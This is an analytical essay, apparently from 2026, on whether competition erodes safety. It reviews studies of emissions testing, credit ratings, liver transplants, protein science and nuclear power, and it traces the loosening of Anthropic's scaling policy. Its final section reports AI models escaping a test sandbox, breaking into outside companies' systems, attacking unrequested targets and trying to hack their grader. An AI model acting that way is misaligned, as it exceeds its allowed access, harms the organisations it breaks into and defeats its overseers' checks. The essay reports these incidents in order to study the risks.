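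Amodei's other examples count against the idea that customers reward responsible sellers. He said Anthropic held back its first version of Claude for about six months, partly to avoid starting a race, and that this had "real commercial consequences". He also said the company's research into how models work internally had no commercial value for about four years. Anthropic deserves some credit for bearing these costs, but the benefits went largely to people who were not its customers.

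Competition could produce a race to the top even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would let less careful rivals set the pace. Customers may reward a developer for making a model more secure but still leave when it stops releasing models, because a pause gives them nothing to use while a rival's product is already on sale.

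## What studies of real industries found

Customers may leave a developer that delays a release, but it is hard to tell from one company's sales how much that threat changes its conduct. Economists have learned more from older industries, where some firms face many rivals and others face few or none. Unlike participants in a laboratory, these firms can go bankrupt, so studies of them can pick up selection as well as incentive effects and value change, though they rarely separate the three. The weakness of these studies is that nobody assigns firms to competitive markets at random. A city with ten garages differs from a village with one in many ways, some of which might affect how honest the mechanics are.

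### When the customer wants leniency

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private businesses, mostly repair garages, to carry it out. It also fixes the price, which in the late 2000s was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages therefore can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail, which harms the people who breathe the fumes. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year, and a regular customer's repairs are worth far more to a garage than the test.

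In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests from 11,423 garages and other test sites between 2007 and 2010. They measured competition by counting the other sites within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each site, which averaged 1.6. After they allowed for each car's make, model, age and mileage, as well as the neighbourhood and the year, an extra rival raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.09 percentage points on average. Only 7% of cars failed, so this increase means that roughly one in 80 of the cars that would have failed passed instead. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

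Bennett and colleagues concede that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open, but some of their checks make an innocent explanation hard to defend. Police departments, utilities and universities run 442 of the sites to test their own vehicles, so they have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these sites did not rise when there were more garages nearby.

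Another test compares cars whose results are easier and harder to fake. A mechanic can turn off a car's warning light by erasing its stored fault codes, but this also resets some of the car's self-checks, which finish only after a good deal of driving. The rules let cars from model year 2000 or earlier pass with two unfinished self-checks and newer cars with only one, so the older cars were easier to fake. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Older cars also fail more often, which leaves more room for leniency, but that alone would make the effect on newer cars smaller, not nearly eliminate it.

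New garages were financially fragile (40% stopped testing within a year), so they help separate the effect of financial weakness from that of competition. With no rivals nearby, their pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than that of established garages, so weakness alone did not make them lax. It did make them respond more strongly to competition. Each extra rival raised a new garage's pass rate by about 0.29 points, against 0.07 for an established one. Bennett and colleagues conclude that newcomers lead a "race to the bottom", but by their own estimates, a new garage becomes more lenient than an established one only when it has at least five rivals within two blocks, and only about 6% of test sites had that many.

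Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition to more cheating. The study measured competition by each carmaker's market share and the number of close substitutes for each model. The evidence comes from statistical models of the industry, and carmakers with many close rivals may differ from the rest in other ways.

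Credit rating agencies also have customers whose wishes conflict with accuracy. A company that borrows by selling bonds pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. The company wants a high rating, but investors, who use the rating for free, need an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business. Then a third agency, Fitch, increased its share of ratings in the median industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

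Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, measured competition by Fitch's market share, which grew faster in some industries than in others. The two older agencies gave higher ratings as Fitch's share rose. A typical rise in that share (one standard deviation) went with a one-step upgrade for about one firm in five, or one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each firm with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances.

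The ratings also became less useful for predicting default. In one version of the analysis, firms that S&P rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as sound, in industries where Fitch was small. Where Fitch was large, they were 2.2 times as likely.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had won business where ratings were already poor or where defaults were hard to predict. They found that companies' accounts predicted default just as well in industries where Fitch had a large market share, so those industries were not obviously harder to judge. They also used a market share for Fitch predicted only from its 1995 position, which later events could not have influenced.

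However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) used a different method to account for hidden variation between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This result undermines the claim that competition inflated ratings, though it does not directly contradict the finding that ratings became worse at predicting default. The effect may also depend on which rival gains market share. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after another agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

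If the original finding is right, reputation is the most likely explanation. An agency that refuses to inflate a client's rating loses money now but earns it back over years from the business its reputation brings in. A new competitor takes some of that future business, so protecting a reputation becomes less profitable. Mistakes also take a long time to show, because a bond may fail a decade after an agency rates it. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with stock analysts, whose work improved with competition, according to other researchers. Analysts make short-term predictions that investors can soon check, and those investors indirectly pay them.

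### The transplant waiting list

Doctors are usually thought to have stronger professional ethics than garages or rating agencies, and many work for nonprofit hospitals, but they still responded to competition. Until March 2002, patients in intensive care in the United States went to the front of the local waiting list for a liver, however ill they were. A transplant centre could therefore help its own patient by moving that patient into intensive care, possibly harming a patient at another centre. Medicare, the public health insurer, fined the University of Illinois $2 million over abuses of this kind. According to press reports, some of its supposedly critical patients had been spending weekends at home.

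Snyder (2010), in *Gaming the Liver Transplant Market*, compared the year before and the year after a reform that replaced intensive-care status with a score based on blood tests. He measured competition by the number of centres sharing a local supply of livers. Of the 50 areas, 23 had only one centre.

| Transplant patients who came from intensive care | Before the reform | After the reform | Fall |
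|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with one centre | 13.8% | 10.4% | 3.4 points |
| Areas with several centres | 26.8% | 14.1% | 12.7 points |

Subtracting one fall from the other, a method economists call difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed in every area at once. The remaining difference is about nine percentage points. Before the reform, intensive-care patients in the competitive areas had also been less ill than those elsewhere, and that difference disappeared too.

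Snyder warns that this doesn't prove competition caused the gaming, because history and politics, rather than chance, determined how many centres each area had. But intensive-care use dropped abruptly when it stopped moving patients up the transplant list, even though transplant patients were getting sicker. An incentive effect would produce this drop. If doctors had come to believe that fairly healthy patients belonged in intensive care, many would have kept admitting them.

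The gaming had surprisingly little effect on who received a liver. Each centre seems to have used intensive care to move its own sickest patients up the list, so the centres' efforts largely cancelled out, and the main harm was wasted hospital care. Competition can therefore break down a norm without causing the harm the norm was meant to prevent. The small effect here was fortunate, because it depended on all the competing centres gaming the list about equally.

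### When being first pays

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. A team that spends longer on a protein usually produces a more accurate structure, but another team may publish first and take much of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. These scores gave them an objective measure of quality, which is rare in studies of science.

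The researchers could not observe how much competition each team expected, so they estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other researchers would cite the work. They based the predictions on things scientists would have known at the start, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. Teams were about 60% more likely to race each other on proteins near the top of this ranking than on those near the bottom. They finished the top-ranked proteins more than two months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

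Important proteins may be harder to study. Hill and Stein dealt with this by comparing most scientists with structural genomics groups, which receive public money to map a wide variety of proteins and care less about publishing first. About 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists'. On proteins of little importance, the two kinds of team did work of similar quality. On important proteins, the publicly funded groups took more time than usual, while the other teams took less.

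After subtracting the pattern among the publicly funded groups, Hill and Stein estimate that competition made teams finish the most promising proteins over four months sooner, cutting the time by about a fifth, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They think the true effect may be larger, because the publicly funded groups may also have felt some pressure to be first. But the estimate would be too large if the most promising proteins that ordinary teams chose were unusually difficult in ways that the publicly funded groups' proteins were not.

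A survey experiment supports the same explanation. Hill and Stein asked researchers in several fields to imagine a project and varied how much competition it faced. Those who imagined a very competitive project expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. The answers were hypothetical, but in this study the level of competition was assigned at random.

The contest between these scientists resembles an AI race more closely than emissions testing or credit rating does, because nobody pays a biologist to produce a poor structure and few customers ask an AI developer for a dangerous model. The scientists take less care because care takes time and a rival may finish first. The most valuable projects attract the most rivals, so they get the least care relative to their importance. Similarly, AI developers compete hardest to release the most capable models, whose failures could do the most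 damage.

Teams still rushed even though the quality scores were public. Publishing scores is evidently not enough to prevent poor work if the rewards go to whoever finishes first.

Scientists also seem to overestimate how much they lose when another team publishes first. The losses are real but limited. Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023) found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish it. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), second-place projects were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top journal, and the papers received 21% fewer citations. An iSchools post on the research noted that the 877 structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed greatly overestimated both the chance of being beaten and how much it would hurt them. If AI executives make the same mistake, they may be giving up more safety than their own commercial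 interests require.

Structural biology and AI differ in the harm that rushed work can cause. Later teams often produced better structures of rushed proteins, which recovered most of the lost quality. Repeating the work typically costs about $120,000 per structure, and Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. Poor structures can also delay the design of new drugs. But the damage is gradual and mostly repairable, and no single bad structure can cause a disaster. AI developers also know more about their rivals than biologists know about theirs, since they can try one another's released models.

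### When carelessness costs the firm

Utilities once owned all the commercial nuclear reactors in the United States, and regulators set the prices they could charge. After many states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies that had to earn their money in those markets. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. The US nuclear regulator commissioned Bier, Joosten and colleagues to study how deregulation might affect safety.

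*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in several safety measures at nuclear reactors that were sold and at those that were not. After the sales, safety improved and the sold reactors produced more electricity.

A likely reason is that an independent owner loses revenue every day that a fault keeps a reactor shut down. Under the old system, a utility could recover many of its costs from customers whether or not the plant ran well. For an independent owner, good maintenance therefore improves profit as well as safety.

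Hausman's comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from competition, because ownership, management and price regulation changed together. The sales also exposed the new owners to market prices but left them under the same federal safety regulator. And because no American reactor melted down in those years, the data cannot show directly what happened to the risk of a meltdown. A plant might have fewer everyday faults while its owner neglects a backup system that it will need once in a century.

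The American results may not hold in other countries. Benson (2019), in *Unbundling the Atom*, extended earlier American work on reliability to nuclear plants around the world and found that the effect of opening electricity markets on reliability varied widely between countries, with the clearest successes in the United States and Canada. Reliability is not the same as safety, but if American plants became safer because their reactors were kept running, plants in countries where reliability did not improve may not have become safer.

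Competition can also lead companies to do more for other people. Flammer (2015), in *Does Product Market Competition Foster Corporate Social Responsibility?*, studied American manufacturers after large cuts in import tariffs between 1992 and 2005. The cuts exposed some industries to much more foreign competition than others, and individual companies had little control over the timing of the cuts. Companies facing more competition increased their social responsibility activities.

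*Competition Laws, Norms and Corporate Social Responsibility* reports a similar result from changes in competition law in 48 countries between 2002 and 2015. Firms seem to have used social responsibility activities to strengthen their relationships with workers, suppliers and customers. The effect was larger in countries whose social norms favour treating others fairly and protecting the environment.

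These studies cover far more companies than the others, but they measure something less relevant to safety. A company can score well on social responsibility by treating its staff generously and still sell a dangerous product. A company also has a selfish reason to look after its workers, suppliers and customers, because they can take their labour or business elsewhere, but this reason doesn't extend to people who have no dealings with it.

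### What competition rewards

| Industry | What wins business or credit | Who bears the harm of carelessness | Conduct under competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | Passing dirty cars | People who breathe the air | Worse |
| Credit ratings | Flattering the borrower | Investors | Worse, but disputed |
| Liver transplants | Making patients seem sicker | Other centres' patients | Worse, with little effect on who got livers |
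| Structural biology | Publishing first | Later researchers | Worse |
| Nuclear power | Keeping the plant running | The owner, and the public in a serious accident | Better in the United States |
| Manufacturing | Good relations with staff, suppliers and customers | Depends on the activity | More social responsibility |

Conduct got worse where cutting corners won business or credit and others bore most of the harm. It improved where carelessness quickly cost the company money, or where the people who benefited from care could reward it. The New York data also fit the prediction of Dewatripont and Tirole's model for a market with fixed prices and customers who want lax standards.

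Studies of a handful of industries cannot establish a general law, and researchers may be more likely to study industries where they already suspect misconduct. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) also gives theoretical reasons to expect exceptions. It models which kinds of misconduct can survive in different markets. In the model, a market with many small firms is not vulnerable if the firms respond to newcomers by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional response. Cutting AI testing short is unlikely to meet the second condition, because taking six weeks off a test is a scheduling change and the people it might hurt are unknown.

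### How far the findings apply to AI

This evidence includes markets with few competitors, so having few leading developers does not put AI outside its range. Most of the New York test sites had no rival or only one within two blocks, and the first rival had the largest effect, as in several race models. Four-fifths of the transplant areas had one or two centres. The credit-rating studies concern a third firm challenging two others.

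What the firms were selling matters more. Garages that test emissions and agencies that rate bonds inspect their own customers, so their closest counterparts in AI are the outside organisations that test models. If developers could choose and pay their own testers, those testers would face the same temptation to please them. The biologists are a better comparison for the developers themselves.

The nuclear study may apply to AI failures that quickly cost the developer money, such as outages and leaks of customers' data, but not to harms that fall only on outsiders. Nuclear power also offers no reward for being first, since a reactor's owner gains no lasting advantage by starting up two months before a rival.

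A clean record also provides little evidence that the risk of a rare disaster is low. Suppose, for illustration, that competition doubled the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from one in 1,000 to one in 500. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would fall from about 99% to about 98%, so an observer would almost certainly see the same clean record in both cases. Bennett and colleagues could detect a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point only because they had 28 million tests.

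Small changes in conduct can do a lot of harm when a few failures cause most of the damage. Bennett and colleagues calculate that competition let at least 39,000 extra cars pass emissions tests over four years, about one test in 700. They estimate that the extra pollution could equal that of a million cars, assuming the wrongly passed cars were among the dirtiest on the road. That assumption may be too strong, but the same reasoning applies to AI, where one badly tested model could do more harm than hundreds of others.

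Officials in these industries also had powers that no regulator has over AI developers worldwide. The national organisation that ran the transplant waiting list changed the rules for every centre on the same day. New York audited every test site at least once in 2010 and revoked 66 licences. Even so, an owner whose car failed could sell it in a region with weaker rules. American and Chinese AI developers answer to different governments, and customers can switch between their models far more easily than they can export a car. People harmed by a model may live in a country that regulates neither the model's developer nor its users.

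AI researchers also lack most of the comparisons that made these studies possible. Hausman compared reactors that changed hands with reactors that did not, and Hill and Stein compared scientists who were racing with scientists who had less reason to race. The leading AI developers all compete with one another, so researchers have no similar company without rivals to compare them with. They also have no agreed score for a model's safety like the scores the Protein Data Bank gives to proteins. If a developer shortens its tests, researchers cannot tell from the length alone whether it was responding to a rival or its staff had learned to test faster.

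## How AI developers have loosened their safety commitments

Changes to a developer's safety framework are easier to track than changes in how long it tests its models, because each revision is dated and usually comes with a stated reason. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. During that period, Anthropic committed to disclosing more but dropped its promise to stop development if its safety measures were inadequate.

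### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. The policy sorted AI models into levels by what they could do and listed the safeguards required at each level. For example, a model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

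Anthropic promised to test for warning signs at least every three months and each time it quadrupled a model's "effective compute," a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It also promised to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the company could store it securely enough. Anthropic later told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that this commitment was "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

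In a footnote, Anthropic said it would measure the risk from its models against a world without other advanced AI, so it could not call a model safe just because a competitor's was equally dangerous. If other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Anthropic allowed itself one exception. If a rogue state, for example, was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, Anthropic might loosen its rules substantially after consulting governments and making its case in public. An ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards would not have qualified.

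### Nine versions

| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What Anthropic tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three | New threshold for models that speed up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Nothing |
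| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to stop regardless of rivals | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | Nothing substantial | Anthropic's independent trust can request reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | The higher weapons threshold requires a model to replace scarce experts, not just help | That threshold covers weapons as harmful as COVID-19, not only far worse ones |
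| 3.4, July 2026 | Fewer staff must receive the complete risk report | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts the public one |

Some of the early changes look like ordinary corrections. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had not always fully followed its first policy, according to its version log (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and in one area the tests were not designed to show the safety margin the company had promised. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then doubled the interval between tests, arguing that a three-month deadline led to rushed work.

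That argument is reasonable, and three days hardly matter. But after missing a requirement, the company decided that the miss was harmless and relaxed the requirement, and no outsider had a say in either decision.

The May 2025 change is harder to interpret. That month, Anthropic first put its level 3 safeguards into operation and also removed sophisticated insiders from the list of threats that level 3 security had to withstand. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model and that misuse was more likely to come from the many people using it. This explanation does not involve rivals and may well be right, but the timing invites suspicion because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it.

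By then Anthropic had also reversed its position on competitors. In a footnote to version 2.2, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It argued that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would still have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. Anthropic had rejected the replacement excuse in a 2023 footnote, but adopted it in this one at least nine months before version 3.0 made headlines. The main text still required Anthropic to pause training if its level 3 security was not ready.

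### What version 3.0 took out and put in

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on February 24, 2026. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company's promise to delay dangerous models no longer applies when it believes it is not ahead of its competitors.

Anthropic replaced its old promise with two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever others do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The lists differ most on AI that could dramatically speed up research. Under the industry list, a developer should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor malicious employees with full access could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Under its own list, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security projects, log all its critical development work, have AI search the logs for trouble,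 improve its attempts to break its own safeguards, and publish the findings. Because these are mostly activities rather than results, Anthropic could complete all of them without achieving the results on the industry list.

An appendix on competitors contains the two promises to delay described earlier, one for when Anthropic is clearly ahead and one for when all its competitors at the frontier can show that they are safe. It also promises that if one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to catch up, but won't necessarily delay. All three promises depend on clear or strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which case applies.

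The new disclosure rules are more demanding than anything in the first policy. Every three to six months, the company must publish a risk report that estimates the overall danger from its models and explains why the benefits justify it. The company must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if rivals' models make its contribution look small. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists recent changes to the policy and includes Claude's review of the company's case that its models are unlikely to do serious harm on their own initiative.

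Outside reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, receive a nearly complete version of the report and may publish their disagreements. But the policy requires a review only if a report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions and covers a model that can dramatically speed up research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, welcomed the reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose.

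After readers asked whether Anthropic could still pause in situations that the appendix left out, the company added a passage in April to make clear that it could. Anthropic writes there that it "would strongly consider" pausing in such cases. This statement of intent has some value, but rivals cannot base their plans on it. In the two-firm race worked through earlier, the rival slowed down only because it believed that the first firm had bound itself.

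### The case for the rewrite, and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new version from inside Anthropic, had helped invent this kind of policy in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the first goal of such policies as a forcing function. If a company may not train a model until certain safeguards exist, its staff have an urgent reason to build them.

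In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats Anthropic's rewrite of the policy mainly as a matter of trust. Anthropic abandoned several commitments, including one not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous, and Mowshowitz asks how far that amounts to breaking its word. He reports that Karnofsky, who did not work at Anthropic when it made those commitments, now thinks committing to specific safeguards in advance was a mistake and prefers ambitious goals.

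On trust, GovAI argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep written commitments it won't follow. But it worries that other developers will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own policies without adding anything in return.

Experience under the old policy partly supports Karnofsky's critics. In announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said the earlier rules had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company presumably built the filters because it could not launch a product without them. A public goal that the company grades itself on puts less pressure on a team trying to meet a launch date.

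Early results for the new goals are respectable but inconclusive, because none of the three that Anthropic has met required it to hold back a product while a competitor went ahead. By April it had launched some security projects and written an internal report. It met a harder goal in October, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). That goal was to build a system that finds ways around its biological-weapons filters at least as effectively as all the outsiders it pays to look for them.

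Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed the rewrite among reasons to doubt what Anthropic stands for. He also listed the company's separate compliance framework, a weaker document that he said has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei replied at length and defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. This defence is hard to assess because the flexibility to drop bad rules also lets a company drop rules that are merely inconvenient.

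### A threshold arrives

In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic reached its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research, which shows what the rewrite changed in practice. The company counts the threshold as met if it sees or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend looks likely to speed up further. Twice as fast means two years of progress in one. If better methods and more computing power would normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, it would have to grow by a factor of 81 instead.

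Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July definition, the threshold would not be crossed if the overall pace of progress stayed level, even if progress was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. The company said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which it had found difficult to define.

On November 5, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. METR calculated that confidential data it had seen implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking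 that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic said that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold by itself.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy required any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress to have at least enough security to stop a state from stealing it. That standard is now on the industry list, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone, and the company commits instead to its own projects, logs and reports. The comparison is imperfect because the old rule applied to models that already existed, so a forecast might not have triggered it, and the footnote about rivals might have allowed Anthropic to avoid the requirement.

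The same threshold defines the "highly capable" models in the appendix on competitors. Under that appendix, Anthropic should delay if it is clearly ahead, until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. In its filing, the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that by the end of the month the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

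### Clauses about rivals at other companies

Other leading developers also have rules that depend on what competitors do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that the company's adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to lower its own requirements if it can confirm that a rival has released a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

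OpenAI's clause is stricter because it requires a confirmed event and sets a minimum level of safeguards, while Google DeepMind's requires only that others have failed to follow. But OpenAI's minimum is relative to a rival's safeguards. If that rival has almost none, OpenAI could meet the minimum with only slightly more, and any further protection would depend on the judgement about overall risk.

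Meta's February 2025 framework has a similar effect through a different test, which is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. A danger that existing tools already create may therefore not count against a new model. Anthropic wrote its 2023 footnote to rule out this kind of reasoning where the existing tools were other companies' AI models.

### Was competition the cause?

Anthropic blames the rewrite of its safety policy at least partly on competition. In the policy, it attributes the change to a collective action problem among developers. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to make "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a commercial race to the bottom "very real".

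These statements come from the people who made the decision, and they offer the most flattering explanation available. A company that blames its rivals looks as if it was forced to loosen its commitments rather than unwilling to keep them, and it strengthens its own case for regulating the whole industry. But Anthropic could have given only technical reasons, and admitting that competition played a part brought it bad headlines. The statements are decent evidence that executives had rivals in mind, though they can't show what the company would have done without any.

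When Anthropic announced the rewrite, it gave three reasons: its tests had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet the requirements for the most dangerous models.

By early 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. These problems justify replacing fixed levels with a broader argument about safety, but they are a poor reason to drop the promise to stop, because the company had until then dealt with uncertainty by applying the stronger safeguards anyway.

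The argument about impossible requirements is stronger. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable states, which called the highest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need government help. Even a developer with no competitors could not achieve it, but that developer could wait, while a company with rivals close behind would lose some of its lead every month. The difficulty explains why Anthropic expected to fall short of its old standard, and competition helps explain why it changed the standard rather than accept a long pause.

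The absence of regulation is a more convincing influence on the new policy than direct government pressure. Amodei met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on the day the policy came out (The Greek Courier, 2026), but their dispute was about using Claude for surveillance and weapons, where Anthropic refused to give way. The absence of regulation also fits with the explanation from rivalry, since a law that bound every developer would have removed much of the reason to fear being the only one to stop.

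Profit-seeking could also explain the change, since even a monopolist would like to be free to release a product when it chooses. Anthropic's promise to stop at serious thresholds also became harder to keep as the models improved, regardless of what rivals did. In 2023 those thresholds were some way off, so the promise demanded little. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, so their mere existence cannot explain why it changed its mind. Since then, competition has become more intense and the thresholds have come closer, and either could explain the decision.

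Anthropic says it put its level 3 safeguards in place alone and "at reasonable costs". It changed its safety commitment because of costs it expected later.

If competition drove the revisions, we would expect developers to weaken the promises that slow them down and keep or add those that don't. Anthropic's revisions fit this fairly well, since the company dropped the promise to stop and added the reports. But a profit-seeking company with no rivals would probably make the same choices.

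Some of Anthropic's actions over the same period fit neither story. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei listed steps that he said had required large sacrifices from the company, including very strong biological safeguards, support for California's AI safety law SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, and a delay to its Mythos model. He chose the examples himself, and Mowshowitz thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company to take several of these steps. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a simple decline in standards. California, New York and the European Union have also begun to require the largest developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which was voluntary in 2023.

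Competition may even have produced some of the stricter practices. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes, without giving figures, that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice afterwards. If he is right, competition for staff should favour what job candidates can see from outside, such as a published risk report, over what they can't, such as the length of the last round of tests.

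To separate these explanations, researchers would need a comparison like the one Hill and Stein made among biologists. If a court order or chip shortage delayed one developer's launch for reasons unrelated to safety, and its rivals then lengthened their tests, competition had probably been shortening them. Internal records of release decisions would also help, particularly if they showed what the safety staff asked for before anyone mentioned a competitor.

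Anthropic's appendix on competitors offers another way to test whether competition explains its looser rules. A company that loosened its rules only because of rivals should be willing to delay once it has clear evidence of a lead. If Anthropic had that evidence and went ahead without a strong safety argument, competition would no longer explain much.

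## When AI developers have slowed down despite rivals

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed work on their most advanced models, although rivals were close behind. Any theory that competition steadily erodes safety norms has to explain why they waited.

### Promises to stop if everyone stopped

In mid-2026, calls for restraint mostly asked developers to act together. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, counts a July call by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies among the forerunners of OpenAI's later proposal for shared limits. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that by early September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used a staff meeting to raise the idea of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers. Siddiqui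 thought agreement might be hard to reach.

A developer that promises to stop if all the others do doesn't have to act until they all agree, so a single refusal leaves every developer free to continue. The promise can still be useful if developers are too pessimistic about one another, as the traders in Ziegler and colleagues' study were, because it could show them that a rival would also prefer to slow down.

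### What four leaders said on September 12

On September 12, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were a break-in and the drastically faster progress of AI since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI now helping to build the next generation of AI.

In July, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Amodei described a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the "grader" scoring them.

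Anthropic then searched its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm they have done so, not that training should halt. His plan had three steps. First, developers would let in outside inspectors, called embedded evaluators, with roughly an employee's access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian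 ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

Leaders of three other developers endorsed the essay within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Elon Musk, who heads xAI, wrote "Dario is right." This was a surprise because he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but he promised nothing. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". He had also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That decision postponed a chance to raise money but did not limit OpenAI's models. Hassabis said the direction was correct and the details needed "working through".

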